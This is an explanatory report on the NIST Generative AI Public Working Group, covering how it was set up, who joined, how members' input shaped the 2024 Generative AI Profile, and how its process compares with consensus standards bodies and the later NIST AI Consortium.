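# The NIST Generative AI Public Working Group: Membership, Structure and Working Methods

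## Why NIST set up the working group and what it was asked to do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Generative AI Public Working Group (GAI PWG), an open volunteer body, on 22 June 2023 to gather advice on managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, code, images, video or music. More than 2,500 people joined. NIST used their input in the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a guide for organisations that build or use such systems, published in July 2024. NIST seems never to have announced that the group had closed, but it was describing the group in the past tense by the time the guide came out.

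### NIST, the AI RMF and profiles

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, runs technical evaluations and contributes to standards. It is a non-regulatory agency and cannot make binding rules for companies or penalise them, so anything the working group produced would be advice unless another body made it binding. In a 2023 TechTarget interview, *U.S. concern about generative AI risks prompts NIST study*, Elham Tabassi, a senior NIST official who led its work on AI risk, said that NIST was agnostic about draft AI laws. She said that laws do not specify how to define safety or which tests to run, and that NIST's job was to supply the technical groundwork for that.

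NIST had already published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide, in January 2023 after about 18 months of work. The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map means setting out where a system will run, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those risks and tracking them, and manage means deciding which of them to treat and treating them. Each function is divided into categories and then into subcategories, which are numbered outcomes. For example, an organisation satisfies Govern 1.1 when it understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI.

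The AI RMF's outcomes are general enough to apply to both a credit-scoring model and a chatbot, so operators have to work out much of the detail, which a profile is meant to supply. The Generative AI Profile (NIST, 2024), which shares the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* with the AI RMF, defines a profile as an implementation of the framework's functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting, application or technology, based on the user's requirements, resources and risk tolerance. Some profiles are narrow, such as one on inclusive hiring listed in the slide deck *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, June 2024). The Generative AI Profile is "cross-sectoral" because hospitals, banks and software firms can all use the same language model and face many of the same problems.

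### Where the idea came from

Tabassi gave the fullest account of the group's origin on 7 May 2024 in *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (Haddad, 2024), an episode of the Washington AI Network podcast. NIST's staff were finishing the AI RMF when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She said they already knew the technology from earlier image generators such as DALL-E, and had tried to write a framework that would not date quickly. NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023. GPT-4 followed in March (Tabassi said February), and generative AI came to dominate discussion of AI.

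NIST then put together a group of experts and began asking people outside the agency whether the AI RMF was still relevant or needed immediate changes. They said it was still relevant, but that NIST also had to understand the risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and think about how to manage them. NIST set up the public working group in response.

Tabassi did not say how many people NIST interviewed or who they were, and she was speaking more than a year later about a framework she had helped write. NIST also had an interest in hearing that a document only weeks or months old did not need rewriting. Still, her account fits what the agency did. When NIST announced the group in June 2023, it presented the work as building on the AI RMF and did not suggest revising it. The finished profile covers risks "novel to or exacerbated by" generative AI, which is close to the experts' answer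 as she reported it.

The group also met a political demand, which Tabassi's account leaves out. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, announced it herself in the same week that President Biden met AI experts in San Francisco, and NIST linked the two events. It seems likely that NIST's staff had a technical reason to want a profile, while the administration wanted visible action on generative AI. A volunteer group with a 17-day sign-up window served both aims.

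### The three goals and what became of them

NIST gave the group a short-term, a midterm and a longer-term goal. The short-term goal was to gather input for a profile showing how to apply the AI RMF to generative AI, and people who signed up could choose to help develop the text. The group met this goal. NIST issued a draft in April 2024 and the final version in July, in which it acknowledged the group's contribution. NIST also wrote in the final version that the group's focus "was limited to" governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, although the June 2023 announcement had set no such limit. NIST acknowledges that the profile's suggested actions mainly address those four topics.

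The midterm goal was to support NIST's work on testing, evaluation and measurement. Tabassi gave this more prominence than the announcement did. She told TechTarget that the group would first work on a standardised way to verify models before release and a common way to report the tests. Companies said they knew how to test their products, but outsiders did not know what the companies were doing. She acknowledged that NIST had little to offer at that point. NIST usually takes an algorithm into the laboratory, runs data through it and measures its accuracy, but she did not think this would work for systems whose effects depend on the people and setting around them.

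The one concrete piece of testing work the announcement named was support for NIST's participation in the AI Village at DEF CON 2023, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. That August the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, co-organised a public red-teaming contest in which participants tried to make language models misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release, put attendance at 2,244. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 challenges, such as getting a model to get a calculation wrong or to insist that an invented city was real.

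It is unclear what, if anything, the working group did for this event. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury's listing for a conference talk, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, counted NIST itself among the observers "coming to learn from hackers", and the press release named NIST as a partner in a paper planned for October 2023. Mislove (2023), a White House official, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the contest drew on the risks set out in the AI RMF. None of these accounts mentions the working group, and AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a long retrospective by one of the organisers, credits the White House science office but does not mention NIST at all.

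The working group also had little time to contribute to the contest, and NIST probably gained more from the event than the group added to it. Planning began after the 2022 conference, and the organisers announced the contest on 4 May 2023, seven weeks before the working group existed. When sign-up for the group closed on 9 July, the contest was about a month away.

Some of what NIST learned may have reached the profile, whose appendix covers red-teaming by the general public and notes that it can work better with large groups. NIST also started new testing work in 2024, including a challenge series on telling AI-generated content from human work. The release that announced the series, *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*, does not mention the working group. Tabassi's slides show a project team under Reva Schwartz that included Patrick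 Hall, Shomik Jain and Rumman Chowdhury, who had co-organised the DEF CON contest. The profile credits Schwartz, Hall and Jain.

In the longer term, the group was supposed to explore how generative AI could help with problems in health, the environment and climate change. No output for this goal has come to light, and NIST does not seem to have explained why. One plausible reason is that four months after the launch, the agency was given a deadline for the profile and several other documents. The profile says the group limited itself to four topics, which do not include this goal. It discusses the environment as an area of risk, because training and running large models takes a great deal of computing and may harm ecosystems.

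### Executive Order 14110 and its deadline

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. Section 4.1, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop "a companion resource" to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. Before the order, the generative AI profile had been a short-term goal with no deadline.

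Section 4.1 does not mention the working group or prescribe a way of collecting input. NIST connected the group to the task in *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, a web page that described the group's work on a profile as supporting the assignment. NIST would combine that work with replies to a request for information, a formal notice by which a US agency invites written input before it drafts a document, and then release a draft for public comment. NIST also found a use for the members' input in another of the order's tasks, described on its page *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*. The June 2023 goals had not mentioned such a report, though content provenance was among the group's topics.

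Although NIST had 270 days to complete the profile, it had less than eight weeks to revise the text after comments closed on 2 June. It had published the draft 88 days before the deadline. Its Editorial Review Board approved the final version on 25 July, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* announced publication the next day, the day of the deadline.

Tabassi told Haddad that the order brought "urgency and speed" to work already in progress. That seems fair, since NIST had announced its plan for a profile four months before the order and would probably have written one anyway, on a looser timetable and perhaps with a different scope. The profile's opening sentence, however, presents it as a response to the order.

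The order also showed how voluntary guidance can become binding. It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and directed officials to then take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. That instruction referred to the AI RMF but did not mention a generative AI profile.

The main dates, from the order, NIST's releases, Tabassi's slides and the organisers of the DEF CON contest, run as follows.

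| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI RMF |
| 4 May 2023 | Organisers and the White House announce the DEF CON contest |
| 22 June 2023 | Raimondo announces the working group |
| 9 July 2023 | Sign-up for the group closes |
| August 2023 | The DEF CON contest takes place |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| December 2023 | NIST publishes its request for information, which closes in February 2024 |
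| 29 April 2024 | NIST releases the draft profile |
| 2 June 2024 | The comment period ends |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST publishes the final profile |

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, six months after NIST had met the deadline. A later order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required officials to identify actions taken under the revoked order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. The profile was open to that review because it cites the revoked order as its basis, whereas NIST had created the working group before that order existed.

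### Whether NIST ever closed the group

NIST does not appear to have announced that the group has closed. It last updated its page announcing the group on 8 April 2026, but the page still invites people to sign up by 9 July 2023 and includes no statement that the work is over. The best evidence that the group has ended is the profile, which says that the group "was" an open and collaborative process.

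By then NIST's attention had moved to a new AI safety consortium. Three days after the order, NIST (2023) invited organisations to join the consortium and called it and its parent institute central to the order's tasks, including the generative AI companion. The invitation did not mention the public working group. By June 2024 the consortium had its own group on risk management for generative AI. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, lists six current areas of work and does not mention the public working group either.

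The group most likely lapsed once NIST had the input it needed. Tabassi described working with its members over the summer of 2023 until the order came out, so its active phase probably ended between October 2023 and July 2024, though any more exact date would be a guess.

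## Who could join and how members took part

### Signing up

To join, people filled in an online form by 9 July 2023. NIST asked for volunteers, including technical experts from companies and the public sector. It said they would work in a shared online workspace and could choose to help develop the profile. The wording implies that someone could join without working on the profile, though NIST did not explain what such a member would do.

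NIST posted the invitation on its website and emailed it to its AI mailing list. Four days after the launch, the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work in the US, passed it on in ANSI's *New NIST Public Working Group to Address Risks of Generative AI* (2023). The invitation also appeared on a forum of the American Economic Association. None of these notices set a minimum qualification for joining.

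Tabassi told Haddad that the group was open to any individual who wanted to sign up, but that a security check kept out "certain individuals from certain countries" because NIST is part of the government. She did not name the countries or say how many people the check excluded, and it is unclear whether the check was based on citizenship, residence or employer. Later in the interview, she said that organisations entering NIST's AI tests go through a regular government process, and that foreign nationals face extra checks by experts inside or outside NIST. The working group's check may have been similar, but she did not connect the two.

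Neither the announcement nor the email mentions a fee, an employer's approval or a duty to disclose financial interests. As far as the public record shows, a chatbot developer's employee and a retired teacher could join on the same terms. The form may have included questions about some of these matters, and some employees would have needed permission under their employers' rules.

### What the membership figure shows

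The figure of more than 2,500 members comes from a release of 29 April 2024, in which the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, announced the draft profile and said the draft drew on input from a group of that size. The release includes no explanation of how the members were counted. The number could cover everyone who submitted the form, everyone who passed the security check or everyone with access to the workspace.

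The release also doesn't give the number of members who contributed. Someone who signed up, read one document and never returned would still be a member. Some later summaries gave the membership figure more weight than the release did. A legal briefing on JD Supra described the profile as "developed by" a group of more than 2,500 members, which suggests that every member was a co-author. The release's phrase, "drawing on input from", is a much weaker claim, and there is no public evidence for the stronger one.

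NIST does not appear to have published a list of the working group's members or a breakdown by sector or country. It did list those who replied to its request for information. That list has 242 entries, only 13 of them anonymous, and includes Anthropic, National Nurses United and the US Chamber of Commerce.

Most of the identifiable members are people who mentioned the group in their own writing, so they are not a representative sample. Dennis McDonald, a consultant in Virginia who works on IT and data projects, published the introduction he wrote for the group as *My Interest in the “NIST Generative AI Public Working Group (NIST GAI-PWG)”*. Ken Huang runs DistributedApps.ai, an AI safety consulting and training company. In *RFI for NIST AI Executive*, a reply to the request for information, Huang and Bousaidi cited the company's earlier collaboration with the working group as part of its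 experience. Both examples come from industry, and no member from a university or civil society organisation seems to have left a comparable account, though some very probably joined.

Huang's case also shows how easily readers can mistake one participant for the whole group. In its list of replies, NIST names the working group among the bodies behind his submission, as if the group had filed its own comment. The document names two authors, Huang and Mehdi Bousaidi of HORUS Technology Solutions, and neither claims to speak for the group.

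### The workspace and the written work

NIST called the workspace "collaborative" in 2023 and "virtual" in the final profile, without naming the software or describing how members used it. McDonald's posts are the best account of what happened there. When he joined, he introduced himself with a short statement of his interests and links to articles on his website. He argued that AI differs from earlier automation because it can change how people make decisions and who makes them. For that reason, he thought placing humans at key points in a process might not be enough, and organisations may also have to change how they measure risk.

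NIST then sent members a short concept note for the profile. McDonald, in *Risk Management & AI Governance* (2023), quoted its statement that NIST "expects and encourages direct critique and challenging of its content". The note had numbered lines, which made detailed comments easier. Its governance table listed seven AI RMF subcategories, with three blank columns beside them:

- "About", which appears to have been for explaining how the outcome applied to generative AI
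- "Suggested Actions", for the steps an organisation could take
- "Transparency and Documentation", for what it should disclose or record

McDonald filled in all three columns for all seven subcategories and added a fourth column on how AI could help. He treated the outcomes like requirements in a government tender. For Govern 1.7, which concerns retiring AI systems safely, he compared the task to handing over a contract, with its documents, training and staff, to a new supplier. He also objected that the note left the meaning of "lifecycle" unclear, because a company that builds on someone else's model faces different decisions at different stages from one that uses the model directly.

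He published these comments on his own website, and it is not clear whether he also posted them in the workspace. He probably wrote them in or soon after August 2023, because he described that month's dispute over Zoom's terms of service as recent. That timing fits Tabassi's recollection that NIST worked with the group over the summer.

In February 2024 Bich-Thuy Le replied to the request for information with a table marked "draft" and covered in her own notes. It may be a later, partly filled-in version of McDonald's table. It has the same columns and covers the same seven subcategories, plus Govern 1.2 and 1.3. The last column now contains questions for an organisation to answer, such as whether its inventory of AI systems has an owner. Le's notes are often practical. For example, where the draft suggested more frequent internal audits, she warned that this could overburden staff and produce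 poor audits, and proposed basing the frequency on risk.

Le did not say whether she was a member or where she got the table. The working group is the most likely source, since NIST did not release its public draft until almost three months later, but a colleague could have passed the table to her. One of its suggested actions is to report powerful foundation models under the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 14110 used that law to require such reports, so this version was probably written after the order was issued on 30 October 2023. If the table did come from the group, members were still seeing drafts after the summer that Tabassi described.

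NIST does not seem to have published agendas, minutes, recordings or a timetable for any meetings, and McDonald does not mention a meeting in either post. The group may well have met online, given its size, but there is no public record of this.

The same goes for subgroups and their leaders. Tabassi's June 2024 slides show the group only as an entry on a timeline. The five working groups listed in the slides, on subjects such as red-teaming and synthetic content, belonged to the later consortium. NIST may have divided the public group's members by topic, but this is a guess based on the concept note's separate governance section and McDonald's plan to write about provenance later.

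### The four topics

NIST limited the group to governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The governance question below comes from the concept note. The other examples come from an appendix to the final profile, where NIST explained these topics after most of the group's work was done. The examples show what each topic covers, but members may have debated other questions.

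The concept note's governance questions included how generative AI would change an organisation's practices and which professions would need new roles. NIST later asked the public a very similar question. In *Commentary for RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, Underwood (2024) quoted it and answered that specialists in each field need a larger role. He wrote that security and privacy for AI in radiology differ substantially from those for AI in self-driving cars, and that organisations cannot leave such distinctions to computer scientists.

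A watermark is one tool for content provenance. It is a signal, placed in a text, image or recording, that people or software can detect later. A company might ask how durable its watermark needs to be, given the computing resources required.

In pre-deployment testing, a developer or user checks a system before putting it into service. NIST says in the profile that passing a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a model has the skills to do the job, because the exam was designed for people. Laboratory tests can also miss problems that appear only when people use the system in their own ways.

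The main difficulty with incident disclosure is deciding which failures to record and who should report them. The profile notes that no formal reporting channels existed in 2024. Several public databases collected incidents, but the operators of each chose which cases to include. Some tracked incidents by the amount of media coverage, so a harm that no journalist noticed could go unrecorded.

The limit made the work more manageable but reduced the value of the group's varied membership. The final profile describes 12 risks, including environmental impacts and intellectual property, neither of which is among the four topics. McDonald had named intellectual property as one of his interests and could raise it under Govern 6.1, which covers infringement by or through third parties. An expert on the energy use of data centres would have found it harder to contribute.

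### The case for open entry and its weaknesses

Tabassi told Haddad that NIST had good scientists but not all the answers. It needed to hear from computer scientists, statisticians and engineers, and also from the psychologists, sociologists and cognitive scientists who study the impact of technology. Open entry let people NIST had never heard of put themselves forward, so the agency did not have to know in advance which kinds of knowledge mattered, as it would have if it had chosen a small panel.

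It also took little to join. McDonald could criticise a NIST concept note line by line about eight months before the public saw a draft, and he had experience of contracts and project management that a panel of machine learning researchers might have lacked. Tabassi said that working with outsiders also increased NIST's capacity, which was limited by its number of staff and the hours in a day.

Members could join in a few minutes, but contributing took much longer. McDonald's response to one table had 28 entries, and Le's notes on the fuller draft would have taken many hours. NIST called for volunteers and did not offer to pay them. People whose employers counted this as work could do more of it than people who had to fit it into their evenings.

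Companies had good reason to pay for that time. The law firm Wiley wrote in *NIST Announces Generative AI Working Group* (2023) that membership could be "an important opportunity to help shape future guidance". Independent consultants could cite the work as a credential, as Huang's company did. A tenants' association or a small charity would have had less to gain commercially and fewer staff to spare. Businesses and consultants probably did a disproportionate share of the work, but without a breakdown of members or contributions, nobody outside NIST can check this.

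The apparent lack of a rule on disclosing interests makes this more of a problem. McDonald volunteered his background when he introduced himself, and others may have done the same. But if a member proposed weaker testing requirements, the rest might not have known whether that person's employer sold the models to be tested.

Members also had no constituency to answer to. A nurse who joined could explain how a hospital might use a chatbot, but could not commit a nurses' union to a position or report back to one. Because members were self-selected, NIST cannot infer from agreement among those active in the workspace how many people outside it agree. This matters more if NIST or anyone else presents the result as the view of the public or of the AI industry than if NIST only wanted objections and practical examples, since a good objection is useful whoever makes it.

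The request for information, whose replies NIST planned to combine with the group's work, partly made up for this. National Nurses United, Greenpeace USA and many trade associations replied as organisations, and 20 states sent a joint response. However, the request closed in February 2024, months after members had begun commenting on the concept note, so organisations that relied on it started later.

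## How NIST turned members' input into a published text

### The group's drafts in 2023

NIST wrote the starting text and asked members to criticise it. The 2023 concept note, as McDonald quoted it, gave NIST's "initial perspective" on a profile and invited "broad feedback from working group members". Members could propose entries for the blank columns in the note's governance table. There is no sign that they could change NIST's wording, or that NIST needed their agreement before changing it.

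NIST also ran the group. In an appendix to the final profile, NIST thanked nine people it described as the group's staff leads: Reva Schwartz, Martin Stanley, Kyra Yee, George Awad, Luca Belli, Harold Booth, Mat Heyman, Yooyoung Lee and Mark Przybocki. It did not name an overall coordinator or say which leads handled which of the four topics.

By February 2024 someone had filled in the blank columns. Le attached the result to her reply to the request for information, which NIST posted online with the other replies. The file does not name the tables' author, but the wording of the final profile leaves little doubt about where they came from. Under Govern 1.2, the tables list 24 practices that organisations can carry over from other kinds of AI, such as data retention, opt-outs and whistleblower protections. The profile's appendix repeats 23 of the 24 in the same order and mostly in the same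 words. NIST dropped the entry on standards for developing models and added two, on secure software development and on detecting synthetic content.

NIST wrote that this appendix's themes came from the working group's consultations. The tables also resemble McDonald's concept note, so they are almost certainly drafts from the group's work.

It is harder to tell who wrote the entries. They share one style, and many of the lists are in roughly alphabetical order, so at least one editor had probably worked through them. Members may have supplied much of the content, but some of their ideas were already missing. For Govern 1.1, on legal requirements, McDonald had suggested that organisations show compliance through a lawyer's statement, third-party certification or detailed evidence. None of these is among the nine actions for Govern 1.1 in Le's tables.

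### The request for information

In December 2023 NIST asked the wider public for input to combine with the group's work. Respondents had a list of questions but no draft profile to comment on, unless they had obtained one, as Le had. They could give NIST ideas and evidence but had little chance to dispute the profile's wording.

NIST's authors combined the members' input, but NIST does not seem to have explained how they weighed, for example, a joint reply from 20 states against one member's comment in the workspace. The group's input also went into NIST's separate report on synthetic content, which came out in draft on the same day as the draft profile.

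### The April draft and the comments

The draft of 29 April 2024 was the first version NIST released to the public. People had 34 days to comment, but anyone who relied on the Federal Register (2024) had only 26, because the formal notice appeared there on 7 May. The notice also covered three other drafts, so an organisation interested in all four had to review them at the same time.

NIST's list of comments on the profile has 82 entries, 62 of them dated 2 June, the deadline, and 16 dated earlier. The commenters included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Data & Society Research Institute, Queer in AI and the Tennessee attorney general's office with 13 other states. USTelecom, a broadband trade group, has an entry dated 26 June, although NIST had warned in its notice that it might not consider late submissions.

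McDonald, Huang and Le are not on the list by name, though one entry is anonymous and any of them could have contributed through an organisation. The working group did not file a comment of its own.

Six researchers affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, wrote some of the most detailed criticism of the draft, in their own names. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) called it a commendable first step but found it hard to act on. They said its list of risks came from consulting many stakeholders in the working group, a description that gives members more credit than NIST does.

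Murray and colleagues quoted several of the draft's actions by number, so readers can look for those actions in the final text. One action recommended adversarial role-playing, red-teaming or "chaos testing" to find unforeseen failures. The draft had labelled it as addressing "Unknowns", which they pointed out was not one of the profile's risks. NIST kept the action almost word for word, moved it from Measure 1.1 to Map 5.1 and relabelled it "Information Security". NIST missed a similar error under Govern 1.4, where an action in the final text still carries the label "Civil Rights violations", which is not on the list of risks either.

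Another action concerned minimum thresholds that a system must meet before an organisation approves its release. Murray and colleagues wanted it to be more prominent. NIST moved it from Govern 4.3 to Govern 1.3, which deals with how much risk an organisation will tolerate, and added slightly to its wording. That is arguably a better place for it, but it is still one action in a long list.

They also warned that some actions relied on immature technology. Their example was an action under Manage 4.1 about embedding watermarks, blockchain records or similar markers in AI-generated content. That action is not among the seven that the final text lists under Manage 4.1, although NIST still recommends watermarking elsewhere.

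NIST also changed the list of risks in a way that fits their advice. They had noted that "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" overlapped with "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", and suggested limiting the second to inequality and discrimination. In the final text, the first became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", and the second lost the word "toxicity". Other commenters may have made the same point, or NIST may have noticed the overlap itself.

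NIST was less receptive to new risks. Murray and colleagues proposed six, including job losses from automation, election interference and the loss of human control over AI, but none became a separate entry. NIST gave a general reason in the final profile, saying it had limited the document to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This is a reasonable answer on loss of control, which in 2024 was mostly a concern about later systems. It is less convincing for election interference, because NIST already discusses deepfakes and disinformation campaigns in the profile as present problems. On jobs, NIST noted in the profile that few studies had examined generative AI in particular.

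### From more than 400 actions to 212

The largest visible change after April was in length. The draft contained more than 400 possible actions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. Murray and colleagues remarked that "several hundreds" of actions fell under subcategories marked as foundational, which is consistent with that figure. The final text has 212 numbered actions, with 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage. NIST therefore removed or merged roughly half of the draft's actions.

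Murray and colleagues had mainly asked NIST to rank the actions in the draft. NIST had marked most of the draft's subcategories as "foundational", so the label did little to help readers choose among them. Murray and colleagues wanted NIST to label each action "core" or "non-core" and to sort the actions by how mature an organisation and its technology needed to be. Many developers, for example, did not yet have an internal audit function.

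NIST shortened the list but did not rank the actions in the final text or label any of them as foundational or core. It did say that not every action applies to every organisation, and that advice for developers may not apply to companies that only deploy a system. A small firm using someone else's chatbot has half as much to read as it would have had in April, but it still has to decide which of the 212 actions to take first.

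Lack of time may explain some of this, since NIST had less than eight weeks for all the work and was revising other drafts at the same time. Deleting and merging actions is quicker than grading each one, which would have required NIST to defend hundreds of separate judgements. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, called NIST "notoriously underfunded, understaffed" and thought it had done well to produce the four drafts in time. She saw them as a step towards shared concepts and vocabulary, and did not expect them to be comprehensive.

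NIST's Editorial Review Board, which clears the agency's publications, presumably could have asked for changes. But it approved the profile only one day before the deadline, when any substantial rewriting would have made NIST late.

### What happened to Govern 1.1

For the subcategory Govern 1.1, Le's tables have nine suggested actions and the final profile has one. The comparison below uses only those two texts, and NIST may have made some of the edits before the April draft and others after it.

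| Action in Le's tables | Closest match in the final profile |
|---|---|
| Align use of generative AI with data privacy law | Remains under Govern 1.1, and now also covers development, copyright and other intellectual property law |
| Limit the use of copyrighted, patented or secret material | Merged into the action above |
| Set acceptable use policies that address illegal uses | Moved word for word to Govern 1.4 |
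| Restrict the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Moved to Govern 1.4 and rewritten |
| Disclose the use of generative AI to users | "Consider disclosing", under Map 5.1 |
| Document current and upcoming legal requirements | No separate action |
| Define access and use through management, legal and compliance functions | No separate action |
| Restrict uses where legal compliance may be infeasible | No separate action |
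| Report powerful foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built) under the Defense Production Act | No separate action |

Some of these losses matter little. Documenting legal requirements is already in the heading of Govern 1.1, so a separate action added almost nothing. Reporting under the Defense Production Act was a legal duty for only a handful of developers, so it would have made no sense in a guide for hospitals and banks.

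Two of the changes affect what an organisation would do. In Le's tables, it would have a policy against people using AI to create abuse images. In the final text, it needs "policies and mechanisms" to prevent its systems from generating them, which is a stronger requirement and applies more to whoever builds or configures the system. The advice on disclosure became weaker. In Le's tables, organisations should disclose their use of generative AI, whereas in the final profile they should consider whether to do so, given the audience, risk and purpose.

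NIST also dropped the documentation column from the profile. For Govern 1.1, the column had listed four questions, including whether suppliers had provided enough information for a buyer to assess the legal risks. The final tables instead show which risks each action addresses and which kinds of work each subcategory involves. McDonald had put real effort into the column, and Le had proposed many more questions for it. One of her questions concerned cases in which a company assumes its vendor is handling data privacy, while the vendor, which supplies only the tool, assumes the company is.

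### The eight credited authors

NIST's publication record lists eight authors, with Chloe Autio first and Schwartz second. In the profile, NIST thanked the same eight people in alphabetical order as "NIST staff and guest researchers", without separating the two groups. The speaker biographies for NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium* (2024) give the status of some of them. The table combines these sources with Tabassi's slides.

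| Author | Status | Documented role |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe Autio | NIST associate | First-listed author; AI policy consultant |
| Jesse Dunietz | Apparently federal staff | Computer scientist; led NIST's international engagement on AI and its AI Innovation Lab's standards work |
| Patrick Hall | Not stated | Member of Schwartz's project team |
| Shomik Jain | Not stated | Member of Schwartz's project team |
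| Kamie Roberts | Not stated | Author credit only |
| Reva Schwartz | Federal staff | Led a project team and was one of the nine leads of the working group |
| Martin Stanley | Federal staff | Led efforts to put the AI RMF into practice and was one of the nine leads |
| Elham Tabassi | Federal staff | Senior official who led NIST's work on AI risk |

None of these sources shows who drafted which part. The names in the publication record are not listed alphabetically, so their order may reflect how much each person contributed, but NIST does not explain it.

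Only Schwartz and Stanley are among both the working group's nine leads and the eight credited authors. The leads presumably dealt with members directly, so these two are the clearest personal link between the members' discussions and the published text, although the other authors could also have read the workspace.

Autio's role also raises the question of outside interests. According to her biography in NIST's programme, her consulting clients included NIST, the Department of Defense and Fortune 50 AI companies. Nothing suggests that this affected the profile, and hiring a consultant who knows the industry is a sensible way for a short-staffed agency to get expertise. But the profile gives only her name and doesn't mention her clients.

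### Whether a reader can trace one member's contribution

A reader generally cannot trace members' input in the published text. NIST thanked the working group collectively and did not identify anyone as a member. It also described the group's influence modestly, writing that the profile "was informed by" the group's consultations. That phrase would be accurate whether NIST had adopted most of the members' suggestions or only a few. NIST gave more credit in the appendix, where it wrote that the four topics could not have emerged without contributions from the community and the leads. The group's scope also helped decide which parts of the AI RMF the profile covers. NIST said it left out some subcategories because it had focused on the group's work, and that it might add them later.

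Le's notes are the best test because they appear alongside an early draft and her suggestions are specific. One draft action referred to "training data sources", and Le proposed changing this to "data sources" or, better, "data provenance and data lineage". The final version of the action, under Map 1.1, refers to "varieties of data sources". She also objected to an action on more frequent internal audits, which the final text omits. Much of her other advice had no visible effect. For example, she wanted organisations to record which computer processor a model runs on, since this can change its results, but the profile's advice on AI inventories does not include this.

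Even Le's two apparent successes are weak evidence that her notes influenced the text. "Data sources" is an ordinary phrase that an editor might have chosen without reading her note, and NIST could have dropped the audit action because it was cutting about half the list. Le may not have belonged to the group, and her notes reached NIST through the request for information in any case.

Tracing a contribution properly would require dated drafts, the members' posts and a record of which suggestions NIST accepted and why. NIST does not appear to have published any of these, or a point-by-point response to the 82 comments. In the profile, NIST called the working group "open, transparent, and collaborative", and the process may have looked transparent to members, who could read the drafts NIST sent them and perhaps each other's comments. People outside the group can see how some of the wording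 changed, but they can't tell whose arguments led NIST to change it.

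## How the model compares with standards bodies and the later consortium

The working group's members advised NIST, which decided what to publish, whereas participants in a consensus standards body vote on the text under set rules. NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) in November 2023 and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. The consortium is more like a research partnership between NIST and the organisations that sign an agreement with it.

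| | Working group | Consensus standards bodies | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Individuals who passed a security check | Under US rules, anyone with a direct and material interest; at ISO, countries vote | Organisations only, after screening |
| What they sign or pay | An online form; no known fee | Varies; US rules forbid "undue" financial barriers | A research agreement; NIST's FAQs mention no fee |
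| Who drafts | NIST, using members' comments | Experts on the committee | Members and NIST, in task groups |
| Who decides | NIST | Voters, by set majorities | Probably NIST; no voting rule has come to light |
| Objections | No known duty to reply | Duty to reply, with a right of appeal | No known duty to reply |
| Speed | 13 months from launch to final profile | At ISO, up to 36 months to reach the final ballot, or 48 with an extension | Work began in January 2024; no comparable timetable |
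| Status of the result | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard that federal agencies must normally prefer to their own | Research, tools and drafts for others to use |

### The rules for consensus standards

The US government's tests for a consensus standards body are in Circular A-119, which tells federal agencies how to use standards. The Office of Management and Budget, or OMB, lists five:

- **Openness:** interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
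- **Balance:** a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
- **Due process:** the body publishes its procedures, gives people time to review drafts, lets them see each other's objections and resolves conflicts fairly.
- **Appeals:** someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- **Consensus:** there is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

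The working group only partly meets the openness test, because almost anyone could join but outsiders could not see how it worked. NIST does not seem to have checked the balance of interests, offered appeals or sought general agreement. OMB's circular does not forbid this. Under it, agencies should prefer consensus standards but may write their own where no suitable one exists.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, has turned similar principles into detailed rules. Its Essential Requirements (ANSI, 2025) normally limit any one interest category, such as producers or users, to a third of the seats on a body writing a safety standard and to no more than half on any other body. Members must disclose outside funding that could affect their category, and interested parties can ask for each member's name and affiliation, but nobody could check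 the working group in this way.

ANSI's example of a voting rule requires a majority of members to vote and two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, to approve. On a body of 30, a standard could pass with 11 votes if only 16 people took part. The rules on objections are the main protection for a minority. The developer must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, the developer must report it to the voters, who can then change their votes.

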